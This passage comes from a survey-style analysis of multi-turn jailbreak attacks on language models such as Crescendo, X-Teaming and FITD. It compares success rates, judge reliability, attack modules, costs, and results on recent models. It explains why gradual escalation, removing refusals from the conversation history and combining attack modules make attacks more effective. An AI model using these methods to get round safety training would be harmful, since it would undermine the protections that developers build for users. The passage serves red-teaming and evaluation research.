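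Each of these percentages is the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure", not the share of attempts that succeeded. The researchers treated an opening "I" as failure, because Llama 2 70B usually began its refusals that way, as in "I cannot". This measure can distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%, which would take thousands of sampled replies to do by counting. But the precision applies only to these exact prompts, and a slight rewording might give a very different figure.

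The first word also doesn't reliably show whether the model complies. A model can begin with "Sure" and then write a paragraph that avoids the requested word, or begin with "I" and comply, as in "I'd be happy to". It can also comply without either opening, which matters most for B because an answer to a history question could easily begin with "The". Some of the 63.8% of probability that didn't go to "Sure" may therefore belong to compliant replies, in which case A helped B less than the table suggests. Sampling complete replies and having a judge read them would show how much less.

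Getting a model to swear is also a mild objective. The result shows that a conversation can turn a refusal into compliance, but not how often this happens with objectives that developers guard against more heavily.

### What happens inside the target

Researchers have looked for an explanation in the target's hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* used probes, which are small classifiers that read hidden states. The researchers trained one probe for Llama 3 8B and another for its version with circuit breakers, each on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges of one prompt and one reply. Both probes classified more than 99% of unseen tokens correctly.

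The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations they had written by hand, kept the final, forbidden reply fixed, and varied how many earlier turns the model received. With more turns, the probe generally classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, and adding just one earlier turn usually reduced the share sharply. The share rose again when the researchers replaced the history with a direct request for the objective. Their explanation is that no prompt in the conversation is explicitly harmful, so the model's hidden states stay in a region associated with harmless text, even while it writes the forbidden reply.

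The same study tested whether the target gives special weight to its own words. The researchers removed the labels that mark which parts of the conversation the model wrote and sent the whole history as one user message. The probe's results hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. When they instead prevented the model from using its earlier replies, the share of harmful tokens rose in some conversations and barely changed in others.

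This weakens the second step of the argument. The target's replies matter in some conversations because they supply related text, but who wrote that text seems to make little difference. Crescendo still benefits from having the target write it, because otherwise the attacker would have to.

The study examined only five conversations, all of them successful attacks, and had no harmless conversations of the same length for comparison. The probe was trained only on single exchanges, so it might have been reacting to the format of a long conversation. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much it measures harmfulness rather than some other difference.

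Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming on three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each attack made 20 attempts at each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals, with up to ten turns per attempt. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the attacker's last message separately for harmful and harmless goals, and called the difference between the two averages a harmfulness direction. They then measured how well this direction separated 50 new harmful goals from 50 new harmless ones.

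The separation improved as conversations went on and was best when the model received the full history. The harmfulness direction was only weakly aligned with the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the harm in a multi-turn attack is detectable in the model's hidden states, so the attack doesn't work by hiding it. On their account, this signal is partly separate from whatever makes the model refuse.

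Both studies can be right because they measured different things. The earlier one applied a probe trained on single exchanges to the target's reply, while Husieva and Alvarez applied a direction derived from whole conversations to the attacker's prompt. Harm in a long conversation may appear in the hidden states in a form that a single-exchange probe misses. That would help explain why safeguards developed on single prompts can fail against Crescendo.

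Husieva and Alvarez note that their main result may simply reflect later prompts stating the harmful aim more explicitly. Their harmless comparisons were also ordinary dialogues, so the direction may partly reflect the style of an attack. Neither study adjusted the harmfulness signal to see whether the target's behaviour changed, so neither shows that the signal causes refusal or compliance.

Conversation length can distort the results of studies of this kind. *PsychoPass* converted 7,525 Crescendo conversations into paths through a space of text meanings and used the shape of each path to predict whether the attack had succeeded. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones used all eight, so the classifier was mostly detecting length. When the researchers used only the first six turns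 of conversations at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

### The comparison with the foot in the door

One common explanation of the foot-in-the-door effect is that people who agree to a small request come to see themselves as helpful, and another is that they want to behave consistently. Simhi and colleagues' finding that models that have answered one request tend to answer the next is compatible with a similar effect in models.

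The target probably doesn't comply out of a wish for consistency, though. If it did, removing the labels that identified the earlier replies as its own should have changed the probe's results, but removing them made almost no difference.

The profanity experiment is also hard to reconcile with the human effect, in which a person who has agreed to a small favour then agrees to a larger one, usually stated openly. Llama 2 answered two related questions but almost certainly refused the third request when it was stated openly. Crescendo also deletes refusals from the target's conversation history, which nobody can do to a person's memory.

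### More context or more attempts?

A gradual attack may succeed mainly because it makes more attempts. An attacker who runs a five-turn conversation ten times can send up to fifty prompts. *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) argues for roughly this explanation. It found that automated multi-turn attacks were about as effective as repeatedly sampling single-turn attacks, once the comparison accounted for what an attacker learns from refusals.

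Some of the best-known evidence for multi-turn attacks doesn't address this objection. Li, Han and colleagues reported in 2024 that human testers achieved over 70% of HarmBench objectives against defences that had kept the success rate of automated single-turn attacks below 10%. That comparison changes the number of turns and also replaces a program with a skilled person.

Many successes also come too early for much context to build up. The figures in *PsychoPass* imply that about seven in eight successful Crescendo conversations ended within five turns. This fits with attackers mostly needing a few tries, though a short escalation would produce the same figures.

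*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* removed the earliest prompts from successful conversations by X-Teaming and by TROJail, an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning. It then sent the remaining prompts in a new chat, where the target wrote new replies. The averages imply that the last prompt alone was enough in about 54% of X-Teaming's two-turn successes and 64% of TROJail's. X-Teaming's five-turn successes needed about half of their prompts on average.

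Much of the gradual approach may therefore be unnecessary once the attacker has found the right prompts. But half of a five-turn attack is still two or three turns, so the final prompt often did need some context. The method also probably overstates how much history an attack can do without, because it looks for the shortest sequence that works, and every length it tries gives the target another chance to comply by luck. The tests did not include Crescendo, whose prompts may need more history because they often refer to earlier replies.

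In the same study, a longer history sometimes hurt the attacker. The researchers gave failed X-Teaming attacks five more turns, which raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points when the target kept the whole conversation. The gain was 17.4 points when they returned to the highest-scoring turn and kept only the prompts needed to reproduce its score. Some of the extra gain may be luck, because finding the shorter history takes additional queries. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adding more text steadily weakens the target's safety training.

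Researchers have often managed to condense multi-turn jailbreaks into single-prompt ones. *M2S* (2025) did this with human testers' conversations, and other work did it with Crescendo conversations. Separate turns are therefore not always necessary, but context may still be, because the condensed prompts keep much of the conversation's content.

### Evidence that the order of the prompts matters

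*SoK* compared escalation with persistence. In the first condition, the attacker made a direct request. In the second, it repeated the request after each refusal in slightly different words. In the third, it used the Foot-In-The-Door attack, which starts with safe, related topics and gradually moves to more sensitive ones.

| Target | Direct request | Repeated requests | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
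| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request added at most six percentage points, while escalation added at least 39. This is strong evidence that repeating a request in slightly different words can't explain escalation's success, but weaker evidence against the broader claim about repeated attempts. The repeated requests appear to have stayed in one conversation, where earlier refusals remained in the target's context and may have made another refusal more likely. Slight rewording is also a much weaker attack than the fresh prompts that PAIR generates.

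A second test in *SoK* varied the preparatory questions the attacker asked before the final request. Each question had a rating for how malicious it was, and the questions either became steadily more malicious, stayed mild throughout, or came in random order. On Llama 3, the final request succeeded 82% of the time after a steady increase, 46% after mild questions and 48% after a random order. All three conditions had the same number of turns, so extra attempts can't explain the difference.

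On three of the seven targets, all older open models, the steady increase only tied with one of the alternatives. For instance, it and the mild questions both succeeded 96% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. Order seems to matter more when the target is harder to jailbreak. The random order may also have done badly because a malicious question near the start can provoke a refusal that stays in the conversation history.

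The steps don't all have to be small, either. *SoK* also varied how quickly the questions became more malicious, while keeping the total increase and the number of steps fixed. Final success on Llama 3 ranged from 20% to 96% depending on the schedule. An even pace gave 68%, while the schedule that reached 96% made its largest jump at the last step. Even pacing still worked best on average across the seven targets.

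*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, allowed only one attempt per objective and still found that conversations succeeded more often than single prompts from an automated generator. The improvement reached 44.8% for six-turn conversations in the categories where single prompts had done worst. Choosing those categories exaggerates the improvement, since some probably scored low by chance. A six-turn conversation also uses six prompts instead of one, and Zhang and colleagues found that equalising such budgets changes which attacks rank highest.

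Context therefore has an effect of its own, at least in the profanity experiment and on the better-protected models in the ordering test. These results don't show how much of Crescendo's lead over PAIR comes from context and how much comes from extra chances to succeed.

### An experiment to separate the two explanations

A fair test would fix the number of prompts and use the same attacker model throughout. For example, a tester could allow 20 prompts for each objective, have the same judge score every reply, and compare three conditions:

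- **Escalation with history:** four conversations of five turns, in which the target sees all the earlier turns.
- **Fresh attempts:** twenty single prompts, each in a new chat. The attacker model reads every reply and can rewrite the request as freely as PAIR does.
- **Escalation without the relevant history:** four conversations of five turns, in which the program replaces the earlier turns with an equally long, harmless conversation about something else. If a prompt refers to an earlier reply, the program quotes the necessary passage in the prompt.

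If gradual attacks succeed because of extra attempts, fresh attempts should do about as well as escalation with history. If escalation does better, the third condition, which removes the relevant history, helps show why. A much lower success rate in that condition would mean that the target's context matters, while a similar rate would mean that escalation mainly helps the attacker model write better prompts.

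The tester should also replay successful conversations several times, both in full and with the early turns removed. A conversation selected because it worked once may fail on the next run even if nothing changes. Without the full replays, a tester could mistake that variation for the effect of removing the early turns.

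## How success is counted, and which parts of an attack earn it

An attack success rate depends on what counts as one attempt, how many prompts an attempt may use, and which judge decides whether it worked. These choices differ between papers, so the same attack on the same model can have several correct success rates.

### Per attempt or per objective

Suppose a tester has two objectives for the chatbot that must not write about pineapples: a paragraph on choosing a ripe one, and a recipe for pineapple cake. The tester runs an attack ten times on each. The attack gets the paragraph in six runs and never gets the recipe, so it succeeds in 30% of runs and on 50% of objectives.

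More generally, let p_i be the chance that one attempt achieves objective i, and assume that attempts are independent. Over n objectives, we would expect:

average success per attempt = (1/n) Σ p_i

share of objectives achieved within k attempts = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

Two attacks with the same average success rate can achieve very different shares of objectives when each objective is attempted repeatedly. If an attack always works on half the objectives and never on the rest, it averages 50% and still achieves only half of them after ten attempts at each. An attack that works half the time on every objective also averages 50%, but it achieves about 99.9% of them within ten attempts.

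For a persistent attacker, the success rate within k attempts matters more than the average per attempt, because the attacker can start again after each failure and needs to succeed only once. For Crescendo on GPT-4, Russinovich and colleagues report a success rate of 56.2% per run and 98% within ten runs.

The attacks also differ in how many prompts count as one attempt. A Crescendo run sends 10 or 20 prompts at most, while a standard PAIR search can send 90 and a TAP search 340. Comparing PAIR's published 48% success rate on GPT-4 with Crescendo's 56.2% therefore means comparing a whole search with a single conversation.

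Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise a tester can keep going until the success rate looks high, or stop while it still looks low. In their survey, they recorded each attack's target, judge, access and attempt budget alongside its result, and avoided comparing numbers from papers whose methods measured different things.

### Why PAIR's and TAP's query counts differ

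Chao and colleagues average PAIR's queries over successful objectives only, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues average over all objectives, including failures. Suppose an attack may send up to 60 prompts per objective, and it achieves five of ten objectives after 10 prompts each and fails on the other five. Its average is 10 queries by Chao's method and 35 by Mehrotra's, which also counts the 300 prompts used on the failures.

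Averaging the number of queries over successful attacks alone can make a well-protected model look easy to attack. PAIR's average was lower on Claude Instant than on GPT-4, although it achieved only three objectives on Claude Instant. An attack that succeeds only on the easiest objectives will often need few queries, and the average leaves out the harder objectives on which it failed.

Mehrotra and colleagues prefer to include failures in the average because that gives the number of queries a tester should expect to send on new objectives. But this average can make an attack that stops early look more efficient than it is. On Claude 3 Opus, PAIR averaged about half as many queries as TAP but achieved far fewer objectives. Dividing all the queries by the number of successes gives about 229 queries per jailbreak for PAIR and 194 for TAP.

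### How often judges are wrong

To choose a judge for PAIR, Chao and colleagues collected 100 prompt-reply pairs on AdvBench objectives. Three experts labelled each pair, with 95% agreement, and the researchers took the majority label as correct. They then tested six automated judges. In the table, a false alarm is a failed attack that the judge called a jailbreak.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | False alarms, as a share of failed attacks | Misses, as a share of jailbreaks |
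|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Rule-based check from the GCG paper | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Classifier built on BERT, a small language model | 66% | 4% | 74% |

These percentages imply that the set held 43 jailbreaks and 57 failed attacks. GPT-4 therefore missed three jailbreaks and raised nine false alarms, while Llama Guard missed 20 and raised four. These counts are so small that the error rates are very uncertain. For example, four false alarms in 57 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 17%.

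Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard although GPT-4 agreed with the experts more often. They preferred missing some jailbreaks to counting harmless replies as successes, and anyone can download Llama Guard and repeat the measurement. They say Llama Guard had the lowest false alarm rate of the six, but the BERT classifier's was lower. The BERT classifier would still have been a poor choice because it missed three-quarters of the jailbreaks.

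As judges, GPT-4 missed 7% of jailbreaks and GPT-4 Turbo missed 51%, even though the same company released them within a year of each other. A paper that names its judge only as "GPT-4" therefore leaves out a detail that readers need when comparing its results with another paper's.

When Llama Guard misses a jailbreak, PAIR sends another prompt and may succeed again. The judge's 47% miss rate therefore doesn't imply that PAIR's true success rates are about twice the published ones, as it would if PAIR produced only one reply per objective. PAIR reached 88% on Vicuna with this judge, which would be impossible with one reply per objective and a 47% miss rate, unless false alarms made up the difference.

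False alarms have the opposite effect, because a single one ends the search and counts as a success. If every failed reply had an independent 7% chance of being flagged, a 90-prompt search would almost always produce at least one false alarm. Yet when PAIR attacked Claude 2.1, Llama Guard flagged none of what must have been about 9,000 replies. Its false alarm rate on plain refusals must therefore be close to zero, and its errors probably come from borderline replies. A judge's error rate depends on the replies it classifies, so a rate measured on one attack may not hold for another.

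### Correcting the judge

TAP uses the same GPT-4 judge to end the search and to report the result, so the judge's errors directly affect the success rate. The judge's false positive rate is 13%, meaning it counts about one in eight failed replies as successes.

GPT-4 could also give different verdicts on the same reply, because OpenAI's interface did not then allow deterministic sampling. When Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether prompts transferred to other models, they asked the judge about each reply ten times and counted a success if any answer was yes. This catches jailbreaks that the judge would sometimes miss, but it also gives the judge ten chances to mistake a failure for a success. With a 13% false-positive rate, a failed reply would pass about 75% of the time if the verdicts were independent. Verdicts on the same text are surely not independent, so the real figure is lower.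 Still, taking the majority of the ten verdicts would have been safer.

Crescendo's Secondary Judge addresses the opposite error by reversing verdicts of failure that contradict the main judge's own explanation. Russinovich and colleagues say that the Secondary Judge also makes mistakes, but far fewer. Because it looks for faulty reasoning, we expect it to do little about a main judge that is consistently wrong.

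Russinovich and colleagues also scored replies with two commercial moderation services, Google's Perspective API and Microsoft's Azure Content Filter. Perspective rates qualities such as toxicity and threat from 0 to 1, and the Azure filter rates hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence from 0 to 7. Neither covers misinformation, which several of Crescendo's tasks ask for. The services also measure how offensive a text is rather than whether it does what the attacker asked, so a polite article full of false claims could score very low.

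### How complete does a forbidden answer have to be?

Even a perfect judge would need a definition of success. For both PAIR and TAP, the researchers limited the target's replies to 150 tokens, a little over a hundred words. That is enough to show whether the target has started to comply, but seldom enough for a full set of instructions.

*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) measured how much the definition of success matters. It tested a multi-turn attack on six models with one objective in each of seven categories, for 42 combinations. A jury of models from different families, serving as grader, critic and defender, debated each result before voting. The jury used a checklist of what a usable answer would contain, such as concrete steps and real values.

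An attack passed the lenient standard if the answer met one critical item on the checklist, and the strict standard if it met all of them. The lenient success rate was 97.6–100%, and the strict rate was 66.7–78.6% (28 to 33 of the 42 combinations). Most of the models' failures were therefore serious, but up to a third of the combinations counted as jailbreaks only under the lenient standard.

There were also few objectives, and some were easier to meet than others. Shen and colleagues phrased the biological weapons objective as a question for a safety assessment. A model might reasonably answer part of a question phrased this way but refuse it if it were put more bluntly.

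### Five parts of a multi-turn attack

Since Crescendo, researchers have published other attacks that adapt to the target's replies over a conversation, including X-Teaming and Foot-In-The-Door (FITD). Chain of Attack (CoA) prepares several sequences of prompts and picks one. ActorBreaker, which other papers call ActorAttack, approaches the objective through people or things connected with it. In GOAT, the attacker model reasons at every turn about which of several known techniques to use.

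Each of these attacks came with its own budget, judge and rules for retrying, so their published success rates don't show which attack is best or why. To find out, Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench, published in May 2026, which divides an attack into five modules:

- **Strategy** is the general plan for the conversation. It can be a fixed template or a new plan for each objective.
- **Prompt generation** turns the plan into actual messages. It works offline if it writes them all beforehand, and online if it writes each one after reading the conversation so far.
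- **The evaluation function** is the judge.
- **Prompt refinement** repairs a message that failed, without moving the conversation forward.
- **Flow control** decides whether to go on, retry, return to an earlier turn, start again or stop.

For the pineapple paragraph, the strategy might be to talk about ripening. Prompt generation produces a question about why fruit smells sweet, and the evaluation function gives the reply a low score. Flow control then uses that score to select either a new question or another try at the same one. For another try, refinement rewords the question.

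The five attacks in the benchmark fill the modules as follows.

| Attack | Evaluation | Strategy | Prompt generation | Refinement | Flow control follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | five-point score | fixed | online | rewrites from the reply | refusals |
| CoA | yes or no | fixed | offline | rewrites from the reply | similarity to the objective |
| ActorBreaker | five-point score | new for each objective | offline | rewrites from the reply | refusals |
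| FITD | yes or no | fixed | offline | adds an intermediate step | refusals |
| X-Teaming | five-point score | new for each objective | online | uses a model's written criticism | the judge's score |

Shen and colleagues point out that most attacks in this family use coarse signals, such as whether the target refused, mainly to fix the current turn. Their own attack also estimates how cooperative the target is and how much it has disclosed.

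### The same attacks under equal conditions

Zhang and colleagues ran all five attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours against four models. In the generous setting, each attack kept its original configuration and could exchange up to 50 messages and replies with the target. In the limited setting, each attack had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not restart after failing.

They also varied the judge. They calculated one success rate using each attack's own judge, and a stricter rate that counted an attack as successful only if CoA's judge, FITD's judge and the five-point judge that the other attacks use all agreed that it was.

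| Attack | GPT-4o: original budget, own judge | GPT-4o: equal limits, own judge | GPT-4o: original budget, three judges | GPT-4o: equal limits, three judges | GPT-5: original budget, own judge | GPT-5: equal limits, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
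| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |

When each attack is tested on GPT-5 under its own conditions, CoA looks by far the strongest and Crescendo the weakest. With equal limits and three judges, CoA's success rate drops from 81.1% to 11.3% and Crescendo moves up to second place. A developer who relied on the original figures would overestimate the threat from CoA relative to Crescendo.

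The budget matters most for attacks that depend on starting over. ActorBreaker lost 34 percentage points on GPT-4o when it could no longer switch to another actor, and X-Teaming lost 16 when it could no longer restart with a new plan. Crescendo scored five points higher with the smaller budget, but that difference is only eight of the 159 behaviours and is probably due to chance.

FITD's result depended heavily on the judge. On GPT-4o with the original budget, its success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. CoA's judge usually gives success rates similar to those from FITD's judge, but on FITD's conversations in the limited setting, its rate was less than half as high. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack can overfit to it.

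The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to FITD and CoA, because their lenient judges may have ended runs that could have gone on to satisfy all three judges. Requiring all three to agree also means that a real jailbreak is rejected if any one judge misses it. If each judge independently missed 10% of real jailbreaks, the three together would reject 27% of them.

The order of the top two attacks is uncertain too. Crescendo succeeded on 12 more behaviours than X-Teaming on GPT-4o, but on 11 fewer on GPT-5. Crescendo also scored higher on both Llama 3 models, 63.5% to 59.1% on the larger and 45.9% to 39.0% on the smaller. The evidence that both attacks outperform the other three is much stronger, at least with a small budget.

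### Which module contributes most

Zhang and colleagues then replaced Crescendo's modules one at a time with those of other attacks, keeping the budget, targets and judges fixed. Replacing the prompt generation module lowered the success rate substantially. Replacing the refinement or flow control module had a smaller effect, although a good choice of either brought moderate gains.

Refinement may matter less partly because it has fewer chances to help. If the target answers four of five messages, refinement can improve only the fifth, while prompt generation shapes all five.

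The test is biased towards Crescendo, because every replacement had to work with the rest of Crescendo. For example, a prompt generator designed around X-Teaming's plans may do badly without them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try all the combinations.

It is also unclear how much of a good generator's advantage comes from reading the replies. Crescendo and X-Teaming, which write their prompts during the conversation, both did well, but they also differ from the other attacks in other ways. A direct test would keep Crescendo's generator and give it replies from an unrelated conversation. If the success rate hardly changed, the quality of the generator's instructions would explain its advantage better than its use of the replies.

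Another test compared two ways of varying an attack. X-Teaming writes a set of different plans in advance, whereas Crescendo follows the same plan every time and varies only because the attacker model samples its words. Zhang and colleagues gave both generators the same refinement and flow control and ran each up to 15 times, dropping each behaviour once an attack on it had succeeded. Crescendo's generator achieved most of its successes in the first few runs. X-Teaming's successes accumulated more slowly but ended at about the same level.

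The separate plans produced little extra variety. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, opening prompts to GPT-4o from different runs had an average similarity of 0.81 for Crescendo and 0.77 for X-Teaming. Averaged over all turns, the figures were 0.82 and 0.81. Conversations that begin differently may become alike because they all have the same objective.

There is some evidence that flow control matters more on difficult objectives. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) moved X-Teaming into a system where a supervising model can delete failed turns from the target's conversation history. Against Llama 3.1 8B, success on 200 HarmBench behaviours rose from 65.0% to 76.0%. The new version succeeded on 47 behaviours where the original failed, and it had deleted at least one turn in 36 of them. Dou and Yang credit the deletions, but to fully support that, we would also need to know how often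 the system deleted turns in failed runs.

Their results for Crescendo show that a small difference in score between implementations may mean little. Crescendo scored 91.0% in their system and 87.5% in Microsoft's PyRIT. Their version succeeded on 22 behaviours where PyRIT's failed, and failed on 15 where PyRIT's succeeded. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

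Shen and colleagues tested how far a conversation has to go by varying how many phases of their attack they ran. The lenient success rate was 29–36% when they stopped after the early phases and 97.6% when they allowed the later ones. We would expect this if escalation matters, but a longer attack may also send more prompts, and the result doesn't separate the two effects.

### Recombining the parts

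If the module tests correctly identified which parts work, an attack that combines the best parts should beat the attacks they came from. Zhang and colleagues combined parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming into an attack they call CrescendoX and tested all three on 21 models. CrescendoX had the highest success rate on 19 of them.

| Target | CrescendoX | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.4% | 87.4% | 96.2% |
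| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.1% | 49.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 65.4% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5 | 38.7% | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5% | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 21.4% | 0.6% |

The lead varies a lot. CrescendoX beat Crescendo by 37 points on Qwen 3.5 Flash, but by one behaviour on Gemini 3 Pro. The two exceptions are both Claude models, on which X-Teaming almost never succeeded. Adding parts of an attack that fails on a model may well make a better attack worse on that model.

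These rates come from the five-point judge alone, which is a significant weakness. An attack that uses a judge's score to choose its next step will find replies that the judge rates highly, including some it overrates. Ulurmak and Kurban's survey describes this as an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. In the earlier test on GPT-4o, requiring three judges to agree lowered the success rate by 15 points for X-Teaming, which is guided by the score, and by nine for Crescendo. CrescendoX might lose some of its lead if three judges had to agree.

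Small leads should also be treated with caution because scores vary between experiments. With the same judge, X-Teaming's success rate on GPT-4o was 71.7% in the test with equal limits and 81.8% in this one, so a ten-point difference can evidently come from the setup or from chance. But CrescendoX won on so many models, often by more than ten points, that its improvement is probably real.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

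*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, is the broadest recent comparison of closed models. It tested 15 models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Success rates for the multi-turn attacks ranged from 7.89% to 88.30% across the models.

| Target | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
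| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A model's resistance to single prompts poorly predicted its resistance in conversation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same single-turn attack success rate, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in multi-turn attacks. Switching on reasoning halved the multi-turn success rate on Grok 4.1 Fast, so a result for that model is hard to interpret unless it specifies whether reasoning was on.

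However, the two columns don't measure the effect of adding turns. Many of the single prompts were already disguised attacks, which Cisco had chosen partly because they worked well. That may be why Amazon's Nova models did worse on single prompts than in conversations. Conley and Chang use the data to compare models, not to establish causes.

The multi-turn rates are shares of attacks, and the data contain about 4.8 attacks per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them.

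Attacks that Cisco labels as Crescendo succeeded 20.04% of the time, the lowest rate of its five strategy families. Role-play had the highest, at 29.89%. Crescendo performed strongly in MT-JailBench, but the two results may not be comparable, because Cisco's label describes a style of conversation and may not involve the same search and backtracking. Success rates varied far more by target model than by strategy. Within each family, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

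Both Cisco and MT-JailBench found Gemini 3 Pro much easier to jailbreak than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Cisco's multi-turn success rate for Sonnet 4.5 was 12.97%, while MT-JailBench's rate for Crescendo alone was 30.8%. Model rankings seem more consistent across studies than the percentages are.

Neither comparison includes models released since the summer of 2026. One source for those is the system card, a safety report that the developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra filters for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is available only to approved users. Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on Anthropic's standard safety evaluations. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity"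 jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

That last statement is about how serious jailbreaks are, not how often they happen, so lesser failures could still be occurring at a steady rate. Franco's and Gray Swan's results suggest that the newest models resist most individual attempts. But if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 1.4% success rate per attempt that Gray Swan reported for GPT-6.2 Astra would mean about a 75% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts.

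Models increasingly work as agents that can use tools, and an attack's success in plain conversation may not predict its success against them. When Dou and Yang gave their target model simulated tools, Crescendo's success rate fell from 91.0% to 78.0% and X-Teaming's from 76.0% to 55.5%, while ActorAttack's rose from 51.0% to 56.0%. They suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming need, but can make ActorAttack's scenarios more concrete. They used a separate prompt to judge Crescendo's success, so the figures allow a comparison of each attack with and without tools, but not a ranking of Crescendo against the other two.

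## Why these attacks are costly to generate at scale

Chao and colleagues spent less than three cents per objective when they ran PAIR against Vicuna. Feng and colleagues nevertheless call the search in attacks like Crescendo "high-cost". Both can be right, because one adaptive attack can be cheap while a large, varied set of them is expensive. The argument that they are expensive in bulk has five premises:

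1. Each prompt has to wait for the last reply.
2. Each turn takes several model calls.
3. The program resends the conversation at every turn, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.
4. Refusals and intent drift (a slide away from the objective into harmless matter) waste many attempts.
5. A conversation fits the model whose replies shaped it, so a collection of conversations goes out of date.

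All five are true, but the first and third matter less than they seem to.

### Waiting for the last reply

Crescendo can't write its next prompt until the target has answered the previous one. The calls within a turn also run in sequence, because the judge can't score a reply until the target has finished it. In *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models via Semantic Triggers* (2026), each call to an online model took about ten seconds. At that speed, a ten-turn Crescendo conversation with five calls per turn takes a little over eight minutes. Zhang and colleagues tested 159 objectives on 21 models. With one such conversation per objective per model, that would be 3,339 conversations, which would take about 19 days to run one after another.

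But the conversations don't depend on each other, so a tester who runs a hundred at once finishes in under five hours. PAIR's streams can also run in parallel, and Mehrotra and colleagues note that TAP can process all the prompts in one layer of its tree together, although each layer still has to wait for the one before. The practical limit is how many requests the provider accepts per minute.

Some of the long running times in the literature reflect how researchers organised the work. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) tested ten models with Tempest, an attack that searches a tree of conversations with up to six branches and five turns per branch. The experiments took 14 days and made 97,501 model calls, about one every 12 seconds. Young ran each model's 100 objectives one after another, and running them in parallel would have been faster.

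Running attack streams in parallel saves time but doesn't lower the cost, and it can raise it. If PAIR's first prompt would have worked, a tester who starts 30 streams at once pays for 29 unnecessary prompts.

### Several model calls per turn

The target's reply is only one of the calls that a tester pays for.

| Attack | Calls for each prompt that the target answers | Total | Calls when an attempt ends early |
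|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | attacker, target, judge | 3 | – |
| TAP | attacker, topic check, target, judge | 4 | 2, if the topic check rejects the prompt |
| Crescendo | attacker, target, Refusal Judge, judge, Secondary Judge | 5 | 3, if the target refuses |

Crescendo's attacker model summarizes the last reply and writes the next question in a single call. A run with ten answered turns takes 50 calls, and one that also includes ten refusals, which don't count as turns, takes 80. Ten such runs take 800 calls, so testing 50 objectives on two targets takes up to 80,000 calls for Crescendo alone. Russinovich and colleagues cite high computing and API costs as their reason for comparing Crescendo with other attacks on only two models.

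The judge model can cost more to run than the target model. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) tested 300 objectives on 12 models with five conversation patterns each. The judge evaluated every reply, which took more than 72,000 calls because each conversation had at least four turns. These calls made up about $400 of the $600 API bill, even though the judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and inexpensive model.

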